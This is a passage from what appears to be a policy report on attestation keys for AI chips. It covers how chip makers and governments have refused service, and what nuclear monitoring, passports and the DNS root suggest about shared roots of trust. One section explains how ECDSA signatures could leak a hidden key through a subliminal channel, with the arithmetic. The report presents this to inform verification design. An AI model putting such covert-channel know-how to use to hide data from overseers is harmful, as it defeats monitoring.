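- **A hostile owner:** A skilled team could run a small data centre for six months and try to deceive inspectors, with full control of the building between visits. The trial should include keys taken before the first inspection.
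- **Copied factory keys:** Auditors from several countries could trace how a maker creates device keys and look for retained copies. They would have to watch the production line at work, because an inspection of the records afterwards could miss a copy that somebody had already taken away.

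## Would a key holder refuse service to gain an advantage?

Customers notice a refusal of service immediately, so refusals are much easier to study than false certificates. No AI chip maker is known to have revoked the certificates of working chips to win a dispute. But companies and governments have used similar powers for more than a decade, and their conduct suggests how much contracts, competition and reputation restrain a key holder.

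### Intel's list of approved companies

SGX, the older Intel technology behind TDX, runs small protected programs called enclaves. When SGX appeared in 2015, Intel decided who could release an enclave. According to Intel's 2018 guide, a software company had to sign a commercial licence, submit a sample enclave and wait for an approval letter. Computers would start a finished enclave only if its signer was on Intel's list.

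The software tried to download a fresh list each time the computer restarted, so Intel could have removed a company it had already approved. A computer that couldn't reach Intel used the list supplied with the application.

Linux developer Andy Lutomirski argued in *Re: SGX notes from KS/LPC* (2017) that SGX would be just as trustworthy without this list. He called the list "just licensing", rejecting the claim by Intel's defenders that it was a root of trust. As far as he knew, he would have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement even to learn how to apply.

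Linux developers could challenge Intel's control over which enclaves ran, because most servers run Linux. In April 2016 Intel offered them a driver that ran only enclaves it had approved, and they refused it. Intel began planning a change that year, and in December 2017 it launched processors that let the owner choose whose approval counted, according to a timeline by Intel engineer Sakkinen (2019) in *SGX Upstreaming Story*. Linux accepted a driver in December 2020, but it wouldn't run on the older chips. Sakkinen (2020) had warned in *Intel SGX foundations* that it would "decline to work on hardware which is locked to Intel's root of trust". Anyone can now sign an enclave for Linux, according to the Fedora Project.

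There is no well-known case of Intel using the list against a competitor, although a company bound by a non-disclosure agreement might have found it hard to complain. Intel gave way because it needed Linux, and neither a court nor a rival chip maker forced it to. It gave up only the power to approve software and kept the root that certifies its processors.

### When Intel closed a service

Intel's next withdrawal had no obvious target. On 2 April 2025, a date it had announced in advance, Intel shut down its original attestation service for SGX. Under the old system, a relying party sent each report to Intel, whose server checked whether it was valid. The replacement lets customers store Intel's certificates and check reports themselves.

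Users with newer server processors had to rewrite their verification software and obtain new certificates for their machines. Many older desktop processors couldn't use the replacement, because it requires the feature Intel introduced in December 2017. Their owners had to buy new hardware or do without remote attestation, although the old processors still computed as before.

In the long run, an AI chip may be most likely to lose its attestation because the manufacturer stops running the online services it depends on. NVIDIA's certificate chain for a GPU may be valid until the year 9999, but a company has little reason to maintain them for hardware it stopped selling ten years earlier. A treaty meant to last for decades would need a promise about how long those services will run.

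### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has also used signed software to slow one kind of work. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't get them. NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060 that February with a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The driver, the card's firmware and the chip checked each other, so owners couldn't simply install altered software. At the same time, NVIDIA announced a separate line of processors for miners.

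NVIDIA disclosed the limiter publicly and didn't slow down cards it had already sold. In May 2021, it added the limiter to newly made versions of other models and labelled them. This record is fairly reassuring for owners, who could see the restriction before they paid.

The limiter worked badly. In March 2021 NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed it from the RTX 3060. Miners then recovered more and more of the lost speed, and by May 2022 one mining company offered software that it said restored full speed. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, and NVIDIA removed the limiter from its drivers the following month.

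For AI chips, it matters more that a maker was willing to build such a limiter. Recognising a large training run would be harder than recognising one mining algorithm, especially if the developer disguised it. But the holder of a firmware-signing key can treat customers differently depending on what they compute, and NVIDIA did so for an ordinary commercial reason.

### Google and other versions of Android

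Google's Play Integrity is the closest case to a dispute over attestation, because apps use it to check whether a phone runs software that Google has certified. Other companies can build their own versions of Android from its open-source code, but only phones with a direct connection to Google get the highest of three ratings, according to Galaxus' *Banking, Wallet and NFC payment*. A bank's app can refuse to run on the rest.

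Google sets the test, and the bank decides whether to block its app when a device fails. If the bank blocks it, the user is shut out and each company can blame the other.

GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, complained in May 2026 that Google's Play Integrity checks exclude it even though it is safer than systems that pass. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* reported that Google hadn't publicly responded. The checks now affect more than banking. In June, Volkswagen owners who used GrapheneOS lost remote access to their cars, and the project urged them to leave one-star reviews of the carmaker's app (Antipov, 2026, *GrapheneOS призывает к бунту*).

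Four European companies announced a substitute called UnifiedAttestation in March 2026. They plan to test and certify each other's devices, publish the software and avoid a single central server. Galaxus reported that technical work had only just begun and that there was no public timetable. According to Clubic's *Android : l'Europe s'attaque au système secret de Google*, persuading banks to change will take years.

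GrapheneOS opposes the substitute too, because it would only replace Google's gatekeeper with a European one. GrapheneOS would prefer hardware checks based on published security standards. Android already has such a check, in which Google's root certifies the phone's key but each app decides which operating systems to accept. The equivalent for AI chips would be for NVIDIA to certify the hardware and each relying party to keep its own list of acceptable firmware.

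The dispute was still growing in November, when GrapheneOS accused Google of using its licence terms to pressure phone makers that might work with the project. TechSpot's *GrapheneOS accuses Google of pressuring phone makers to stay away* (2026) notes that these claims come from one side. It also reports that Motorola now sells a phone with GrapheneOS, so the project no longer depends entirely on Google's hardware.

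### What the United States has refused, and for what price

Governments have been much more willing than companies to refuse service outright. The Commerce Department's BIS openly described its 2022 and 2023 chip controls as a way to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". The controls didn't involve attestation keys, but they show what a government may do with any key it can direct.

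The terms have also changed abruptly. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and NVIDIA took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In August the White House announced that NVIDIA and AMD could sell chips there if they gave the government 15% of the revenue, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). The government later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for 25%, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. A share of the revenue doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, so the government was evidently willing to trade permission for something else it wanted.

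Friendly countries had reason to worry too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put countries into three groups. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates in the middle group, which faced national caps on computing power. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, so Poland's access had depended on the result of an American election.

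The newest restriction is the remote-access rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit works out at

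12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. The limit is around 330 of the faster B200 chips, or fewer than five racks of 72.

The rule also covers chips that customers already have. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chip never moves and the operator had no part in importing it. Data centres that already serve the listed companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates the rule to 19 November, which would put the deadline at 17 February 2027.

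Another part of the rule favours American companies more directly. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than its Malaysian competitor. The government may have made the exemption because it finds American companies easier to supervise, but it still gives them a competitive advantage.

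WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. The agency used to say that providing computing power as a service was outside its rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, but Congress hasn't passed it. NVIDIA supports legislation that would give the rule explicit authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

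### Commercial and political refusals

A company that refuses service for commercial reasons usually wants the customer to pay for something else. For example, software companies could get Intel's approval by accepting its licence, and miners could buy NVIDIA's mining processors. A government with a political motive may want the customer to have no chips at any price. A state that used its veto in a joint signing scheme could have the same aim.

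Commercial refusals also tend to come with notice. Intel announced that it was closing its service, and NVIDIA described its limiter before the cards went on sale. Governments sometimes have reason to act suddenly, because a long warning lets buyers stockpile. The November rule allows BIS to notify individual companies that they need a licence, as it did with the H20.

A government can act through a company, which makes this difference less reassuring. IANS reports that NVIDIA's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November after hearing from senior American officials. That doesn't show that officials control the company's keys, but a government with some influence over who runs NVIDIA could probably get the company to consider a request for a revocation.

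NVIDIA can also refuse a customer without the public knowing. Its general counsel put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, and Huang testified that he learned of it only later, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. That refusal may well have been justified, but a customer wrongly refused in the same way would have no outside body to hear its case.

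None of these governments or companies stopped an AI chip that a customer already owned, but none of them held an operating-licence key, so the cases don't show whether they would have. According to The Vanguard USA, data centres that ignore the remote-access rule face restrictions on future exports. The operating licences that Bill Foster plans could also restrict the chips they already have.

### How long it would take to switch

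The threat of refusal is stronger when customers can't switch suppliers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated in early 2026 that NVIDIA's chips supplied over 60% of the computing power of the AI chips it counted worldwide. Chips designed by Google and Amazon made up much of the rest, and AMD and Huawei had smaller shares.

Switching is harder than these figures suggest. A customer worried about NVIDIA's commercial conduct could move to Google, Amazon or AMD, but that would do little for a government worried about the US government, because all three companies are also American. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's later count by owner, in which China accounts for only 1.12 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 5.5%. Some of those chips are American too.

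Rival makers couldn't quickly replace NVIDIA's output either. Suppose NVIDIA makes 60% of each year's AI computing power and other companies make 40%. To stop using NVIDIA, countries that buy 5% of the total would need an eighth of the other companies' output, and countries that buy 30% would need three-quarters. The other makers would struggle to expand, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need.

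How long it takes to switch depends on what the customer has to replace:

- **The verifier.** A customer that only wants to stop using NVIDIA's remote verifier can run its own, probably within months. It would still need NVIDIA's signed data.
- **The chips in one data centre.** An operator that replaced its GPUs as they wore out, over an assumed life of five years, would have replaced about 5% of them by the end of a 90-day deadline. Buying a complete new fleet would be faster but very expensive, and the operator would also have to adapt its software.
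- **A country's whole supply.** China has had a strong reason to switch since October 2022. Four years later, its companies were still renting American chips abroad, and smugglers were still bringing them in.

China's experience suggests that even a large country with its own chip industry needs well over four years. China's case is unusually hard because the United States also restricts the machines it needs to make chips, but most countries have no chip industry to start from.

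The United States has also made it riskier to buy Chinese AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS published guidance in May 2025 saying that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules. A Malaysian company that switched from NVIDIA to Huawei to avoid the American government could therefore face new trouble with it.

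### What has restrained key holders so far

Huang mentions lost sales most often as the restraint. He argues that refusing to sell to China protects Huawei from competition and pushes the country to build its own industry. NVIDIA would profit from the opposite policy, so his warning isn't impartial, but investors seem to agree with it. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU company founded by a former NVIDIA executive, raised $1.13 billion in its December 2025 share sale, and its share price rose 500% on the first day, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

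The American government had licensed some H200 sales to China, but by 2026 the Chinese government was restricting them, and NVIDIA later stopped shipping the chip there, as HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports. This is decent evidence that overusing a threat drives customers away. It is weaker evidence that the prospect of losing customers stops a government from making the threat, because lost sales hurt the companies much more than the government.

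Competition law can restrain a company, but slowly. The European Commission opened its case over Google's Android contracts in 2015 and ruled against the company in 2018. Google changed its European terms within months. The EU's highest court dismissed its last appeal on 2 July 2026. In *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle* (2026), Lasota, Palepu and Presutti argue that Google had meanwhile moved from controlling Android through contracts to controlling it through systems that determine which software is trusted.

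| Restriction | What eased it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's approval list for SGX | Pressure from Linux developers | 2 years for the first new chips, 5 for a Linux driver |
| NVIDIA's mining limiter | Miners' workarounds, then the end of Ethereum mining | 20 months |
| Google's Android contracts | An order under competition law | 3 years to the decision, 8 more to the final judgment |
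| The AI Diffusion Rule | A new administration | 4 months, before companies had to comply |
| American chip controls on China | Some licences, but the controls remain | Over 4 years so far |

A GPU may be out of date before a competition case ends. Stored copies of NVIDIA's answers, as in Trust Outpost, give a customer time to negotiate or find a short-term alternative, but not nearly enough to replace its chips.

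Contracts help against a commercial refusal. A cloud provider that pays for NVIDIA's attestation service could claim compensation if NVIDIA withdrew it without cause. But a supplier normally doesn't have to break its own country's law to keep a contract, so the provider would probably get nothing if NVIDIA withdrew the service to obey a government order.

### Commitments that would settle the question

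A key holder could make it much harder to refuse service for advantage by agreeing in advance which reasons justify refusal. One possible rule comes from a legal argument about Android. Since 30 September 2026, certified Android phones in four countries ordinarily accept an app only if Google has verified its developer, unless the user completes a one-day procedure. In *What Triggers the Gate?*, Liduma (2026) argues that EU law lets a company impose a default restriction to protect a device only because of what the software does or is, not because its developer belongs to a category such as "unregistered". The European Commission hasn't adopted this reading.

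The same test would suit AI chips. Under it, a maker could revoke a certificate because somebody had stolen the chip's key or found a flaw in its firmware, but not because of who owned the chip or where the owner was headquartered. The maker could also promise a year's notice before closing any service, and publish every refusal with the reason and the number of chips affected. An outside auditor would have to check the list, since the maker could otherwise call a political revocation a security measure.

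A promise like this from NVIDIA would largely settle the commercial question if the company kept it through a few expensive disputes. But Congress or the Commerce Department could override the promise, so settling the political question would require a US law that kept attestation services running for chips already sold, even during a trade dispute. Congress is moving in the other direction. Such a law would probably also need an exception for stolen or diverted chips, because it would be hard to argue that smugglers deserve the service, and a government could stretch that exception.

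The February 2027 deadline offers an early test. Some foreign data centres will probably keep serving Chinese customers without a licence, and BIS will have to decide how to punish them. If it only withholds future chips, and NVIDIA's attestation services keep working for the chips already installed, owners will have some evidence that attestation can stay separate from export enforcement. If BIS has NVIDIA cut those data centres off from the services, every government that relies on NVIDIA's root of trust will know that its own chips could be cut off too.

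## Can rival states share a root of trust?

A government that distrusts a foreign key holder could ask for a share of the key. Shared custody is the most commonly proposed remedy for the risks of a single holder. Rival states already rely on common signatures for nuclear monitoring, passports and the internet's address system, so there is some experience to learn from.

### A seismometer that neither side trusts

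The closest precedent comes from nuclear testing. Between 1977 and 1980, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a test ban under which seismic stations inside each country would detect underground explosions. The country with the station is the host, and the country that relies on its data is the monitor.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab, worked for years on how both sides of a treaty could trust the same data. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he assumes that both sides are deceitful and that the sensors work, so the remaining ways to cheat are forging, altering or replaying the data.

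The monitor fears that the host will replace the record of an explosion with a recording of a quiet day. Encrypting the data with a secret key shared by the sensor and the monitor would prevent this. But then the host couldn't read the data leaving its territory, and might suspect that the instrument was reporting on something other than earthquakes and explosions.

The sensor could instead send readable data, followed by a short code calculated from the data and the secret key. The host could then read everything, but the monitor has the same key as the sensor and could forge a record of an explosion to accuse the host. A host that had tested a bomb could also claim that the monitor had forged the record, and a third country couldn't tell who was lying.

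Public-key signatures solve most of this problem. A private key stays inside a sealed instrument at the bottom of a borehole, and everyone has only the public key. The host can read and check each record before it leaves the country, but neither side can sign a false one.

Whoever installs the private key, however, might keep a copy. Simmons therefore linked two or more authentication channels, each supplied by a different party, so that each party had to trust only its own part. A forgery would need the cooperation of every party, and no party could plausibly disown a record that its own equipment had signed. Almost four decades later, Aarne and Petrie applied the same idea when they proposed putting two guarantee processors in each AI device, one from each bloc.

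### Messages hidden in a signature

The host may also worry that a signature can carry a hidden message. In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union verify how many of 1,000 silos contained Minuteman missiles without learning which ones. Simmons realised that the signatures on the reports could carry hidden bits. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo, because they can take 1,024 different values.

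In 1983, Gustavus Simmons described a way to hide a message in a digital signature, which he called a subliminal channel. In his example, two prisoners exchange signed letters through a warden. The warden reads every letter and finds nothing wrong, because the hidden message is in the sender's choice among several valid signatures.

The prisoners have a choice because many schemes allow more than one valid signature on the same message. ECDSA, the scheme that NVIDIA's GPUs use for attestation reports, needs a fresh random number *k* each time. If *d* is the private key and *z* is the fingerprint of the message, the signature consists of a number *r*, which depends on *k*, and

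*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) ÷ *k*,

where all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. A dishonest chip could use an encrypted secret as *k*. Anyone who knew *d* could then recover it, because

*k* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) ÷ *s*.

Everyone else would see an ordinary valid signature. The numbers in these GPU reports are 384 bits long, so one report could leak a 256-bit key that decrypts a model. If 100,000 GPUs each sent one report a day, they could leak about 4.8 megabytes a day, so leaking a one-terabyte model itself would take over 500 years.

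A chip maker that had kept copies of the device keys could read this channel. An accomplice without the keys could read a slower one, in which the chip keeps signing the same report until the last 10 bits of the signature match the next 10 bits of the secret. Each report would take 1,024 attempts on average, and 26 reports would carry the whole 256-bit secret.

The best remedy is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, as some versions of RSA do. One version of ECDSA calculates *k* from the message and the private key, but the host can't check that a chip has followed this rule. A state that lets signed reports leave a secret data centre should therefore care about the signature scheme as well as who certifies the keys.

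### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't done so. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations.

*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 Sandia report, recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* describes trials of signing hardware for old and new stations. The trials covered the commands sent to a station as well as its data. Today each station's equipment signs its data with its own private key, and the CTBTO certifies the matching public key. Member states can check the signatures themselves.

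The CTBTO is therefore a working example of an international body with a root of trust. But the host country usually operates the monitoring station, so the country's staff have the same physical access that makes AI chips hard to protect. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes locked vaults or cabinets with switches that detect intruders.

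The same slides add geophysical checks to these precautions. Analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from other stations. *Putting the CTBT into practice* also lists overlapping coverage as a protection against a host tampering with data to hide an explosion. More than 100 stations recorded North Korea's nuclear test in September 2017, so a forger would have had to alter matching records in dozens of countries.

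Networks without these protections are easier to tamper with. GCN (2021) reported that Greek researchers could interrupt and even falsify data from networked seismic sensors, but that the CTBTO's encrypted connections make this very difficult in its own network.

Even perfectly managed keys, which protect against forged data, can't make a host country keep a monitoring station connected. In the best-known failure of the CTBTO's network, four Russian stations that detect radioactive particles stopped sending data in August 2019, a few days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site. The CTBTO said the operators of two of the stations had reported communication problems, and a Russian official said that sending data was voluntary.

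### Cameras and seals at nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps closer control of its instruments. Its newer cameras sign their images inside enclosures that reveal tampering. Its electronic seals pass light through a loop of optical fibre and keep an authenticated record of each time somebody opens the loop. The agency manages the keys, and the host country doesn't help certify the equipment.

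In the European Union, the IAEA shares much of this equipment with Euratom, the European Commission's nuclear inspectorate. Both receive the data from a shared camera, and each has to be able to check it and reach its own conclusion. This is good evidence that two inspectorates can share a device, but weak evidence that rivals can, because both inspectorates want to catch the same cheating. Argentina and Brazil are a slightly better case. After years of nuclear rivalry, they set up a joint inspectorate in 1991 that also shares equipment with the IAEA, but by then they were already on much better terms.

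In Iran, signatures on the IAEA's camera images could not give the agency access to images that Iran refused to hand over, or settle Iran's suspicions about the equipment. After saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iranian officials suggested that the attackers had used the IAEA's cameras, which the agency denied. Iran let the agency install replacements that December, after Iranian security staff had a chance to examine them. But Iran kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it had 27 cameras removed.

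*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) distinguishes confidence that monitoring equipment reports accurately from confidence that the data came from that equipment, at the right time, and was not altered afterwards. A shared root of trust can provide only the second. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector could agree that a particular GPU had signed a report and still disagree about whether the GPU reports accurately.

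### Passports without a common root

States recognise each other's electronic passports without sharing a key. Each state has its own root, which it uses to certify the keys that sign its passports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, runs a directory that distributes the states' certificates and revocation notices. The United States, China and Russia all take part.

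When a traveller arrives, the border computer reads the chip in the passport and checks the signature on the name and photograph. It then follows the certificate chain to the root of the country that issued the passport. ICAO can't issue a passport or sign one on a state's behalf. If it removed a country from its directory, other countries could still get that country's certificates through diplomatic channels, or from the lists of accepted foreign roots that some governments publish.

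In 2018 two American senators revealed that US border officers couldn't verify the signatures on passport chips because they lacked the software. The United States had required such chips from many visitors for more than a decade, and the keys and certificates needed to check the signatures were already in place.

The other failure, in which a state signs false information, matters more for a treaty on AI. In March 2018 two Russian military intelligence officers entered Britain on genuine Russian passports with false names and, according to the British government, tried to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal. A signature check could confirm only that Russia had issued the passports, not that the names were real. A directory of national roots for AI chips would likewise let inspectors confirm which state had signed a claim about a chip, but not whether the claim was true.

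The limit matters less for passports because a border officer can refuse a suspicious traveller for many other reasons, and one false passport admits only one person. One false chip certificate also poses little threat, but a government that certified 50,000 hidden or altered chips could get around a cap on training.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

Rival states use a single root of trust for the internet's Domain Name System (DNS). The DNS translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered the answer. These signatures all chain back to one key. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, controls the key through its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which publishes its documents under the older name IANA.

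Technical experts from many countries help guard the key as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers, seven for each of two secure facilities, and seven more people who hold shares for emergency recovery. These 21 come from 17 countries, and three are American. A Chinese expert has held one of the recovery shares since 2010. A Russian officer served from 2010 to 2023, but none of the current 21 is Russian.

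A signing ceremony works roughly as follows:

1. The officers use their own metal keys to open safe deposit boxes in the facility and take out smart cards.
2. At least three of that facility's seven officers put their cards, one at a time, into the tamper-resistant device that holds the root key.
3. The device signs the keys that Verisign, an American company, will use to sign the internet's top-level list during the coming months.
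4. Staff switch off the device and return it and the cards to sealed, numbered bags. ICANN streams the ceremony online and publishes the recordings.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives the thresholds and also sets the PIN for every smart card to 11223344. Because the PIN is public, the cards' security depends on the safes, the bags and the witnesses. To recover the key, five of the seven share holders must combine their shares to unlock a backup. The backup stays in the facilities, so five share holders couldn't rebuild the key elsewhere.

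The representatives are better described as witnesses than joint owners. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the officers help activate the device, observe the ceremony and attest that the staff conducted it properly. The device and the cards remain in American buildings in Virginia and California. ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) required PTI to be a wholly American-owned corporation and to keep its primary operations and systems in the United States.

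Two incidents in 2020 showed how much ICANN can do without the officers' usual procedure. In February, a ceremony in California was delayed by four days because a safe wouldn't open and a locksmith had to drill into it. In April, during the pandemic, several officers posted their box keys to ICANN and watched by video while staff carried out the ceremony. ICANN was open about both incidents, and the signatures were legitimate. Still, a rival government couldn't rely on a foreign officer's metal key to block an American court order.

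The US government considered real joint custody. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of the options it published in 2008, would have given each of several organisations a fragment of the root key. The government chose a single operator instead.

A dishonest refusal to sign would take some time to do damage, because the policy allows signatures to expire up to 180 days ahead and stored signatures could keep the system working for months. Five of a facility's seven officers would have to refuse to block activation of the key there, and IANA has emergency procedures for missing officers. ICANN and Verisign could harm a country more directly, because they control the contents of the top-level list. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020), PTI checks each requested change and Verisign carries it out.

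A few days after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains, including .ru. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it did not take such action unilaterally. This is some of the best evidence that a body under American jurisdiction can resist pressure to cut off a rival. But the request came from Ukraine, and ICANN has never had to answer a similar order from the US government.

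### The key change of October 2026

Replacing a root is risky because every device that trusts the old key has to learn the new one. ICANN created the DNS root key in 2010 and planned to replace it for the first time in 2017, but postponed the change because its data on how many systems were ready were hard to interpret. It replaced the key in October 2018 and reported minimal disruption.

The pandemic delayed preparations for the second change. ICANN then abandoned a key it had generated in 2023, because the devices storing it were nearing the end of their supported life, and generated another in 2024. Shortly before the switch, Wessels and Arends wrote in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the process had gone smoothly, but they work for Verisign and ICANN.

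The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN said it had completed the change as planned but was looking into reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

The faults that became public were small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported that one administrator's older Ubuntu mail servers had stopped resolving signed domains, and that an ASUS router's firmware contained only the old key. It also reported that ICANN plans to generate a key of a different type in 2027.

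IANA (2026) also reported its sixteenth consecutive audit of the key's custody without an exception. Together with two successful changes of the key, this is decent evidence that a small organisation can look after an important key in public. It doesn't show whether rival governments could do so together, because no government held any part of the key.

### How far the comparison goes

| System | Who generates the keys | Who can certify | Who can deny | Known failures | What was at stake |
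|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban stations | The station's signing equipment | The CTBTO | The host, by disconnecting a station | Russian stations went silent in 2019 | Evidence of a nuclear test |
| IAEA cameras and seals | The IAEA's equipment | The IAEA | The host, by removing equipment or keeping recordings | Iran did both | Evidence of diverted nuclear material |
| Passports | Each state | Each state, for its own passports | The issuing state, or any border authority | Unchecked signatures, and genuine passports in false names | Entry to a country |
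| The internet's root | PTI, at a ceremony | PTI, with three of seven officers | PTI, ICANN and Verisign, all under American law | A postponed change, an abandoned key and a few outdated devices | Access to websites and email |

None of these systems gives rival governments joint control of a private key. In two of them an international body certifies the equipment, in the third each state has its own root, and in the fourth a private organisation signs in front of witnesses. A key that required both the US and Chinese governments to sign would therefore be new. The precedents fit parallel roots much better, in which each side separately certifies the same device, as in Simmons's design.

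The column on denial offers even less support for sharing an operating-licence key. At a nuclear site or a seismic station, the inspected state can withhold evidence from the inspectors, but the inspectors can't shut down its reactors. An operating licence would reverse this by letting the inspectors stop the inspected state's chips, and no arrangement in the table gave anyone comparable power over a rival.

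The internet's DNS root is the closest example of a root of trust shared by rival states, since almost every country depends on it. But a country that lost confidence in ICANN could tell its network operators to use another root or to stop checking signatures. Russia passed a law in 2019 that provides for a national version of the DNS. The owner of a GPU can't switch roots or turn off signature checks in the same way, because the chip only runs firmware signed by its maker.

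Allied states have shared the power to block each other's use of a machine. From 1959 to 1963, Britain operated American Thor nuclear missiles, and launching one required a British officer and an American officer, each with a key. Both governments wanted the missiles to work against the same enemy. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were rivals, never gave each other a key to their arsenals.

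Even an agreement limited to attestation would lack two advantages of seismic monitoring. An explosion shakes the ground in many countries, so a false record conflicts with evidence outside the host's control. A training run produces no comparable signal, although power sensors can supply some independent evidence. A seismometer is also separate from what it measures, whereas in AI attestation the chip being inspected signs its own report.

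### What a pilot would have to show

A useful pilot could start with a few hundred AI chips in a third country that both sides accept. It should include American and Chinese chips, because each government would want to know how the scheme works with hardware it didn't design. The chips would run ordinary research jobs and have no operating licences.

Engineers from both sides would first watch each chip generate its permanent identity key. Each side would then sign its own certificate for the public half of the key. If a maker insisted on generating the key outside the chip, the pilot would already have found a serious obstacle. Otherwise, the two sides' lists of keys should match, and any verifier could require both certificates.

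The next test would check whether chips could hide messages in their signed reports. A team would secretly alter some of the chips to try to leak a known 256-bit key this way. The host's engineers could inspect every report before it left the building but wouldn't know which chips had been altered. If the chips signed with ECDSA, the engineers would probably fail to detect the leak. A scheme with only one valid signature per message should close this channel, but the team might find others, such as the timing of the reports.

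Then one side would withdraw without warning for 90 days. The chips should keep computing, and the other side should still be able to check them with stored certificates and its own verifier. The side that withdrew would lose access to fresh evidence, as a monitor does when a host unplugs a seismic station. If the withdrawal stopped the chips, the designers would have accidentally built a system in which chips need continuing permission to run.

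The pilot should also include a staged dispute. Staff would prepare one genuine record of a forbidden training run and one forgery made with only one side's private key. Experts from uninvolved countries would have to tell them apart using the signatures and the independent power readings. Simmons wanted third parties to be able to settle such disputes, and an agreement would be fragile if they couldn't.

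A few hundred chips would give governments little reason to spy, so good behaviour in the pilot would be weak evidence of how they would behave with a national fleet. The technical failures would be more informative. The two sides should replace both roots during the pilot, including on chips without an internet connection, and count the chips that fail to accept the new roots. If one chip in 1,000 failed, the same rate in a fleet of 100,000 would leave 100 chips that looked untrustworthy. Inspectors would need a way to tell a chip that had missed an update from one that somebody had altered.
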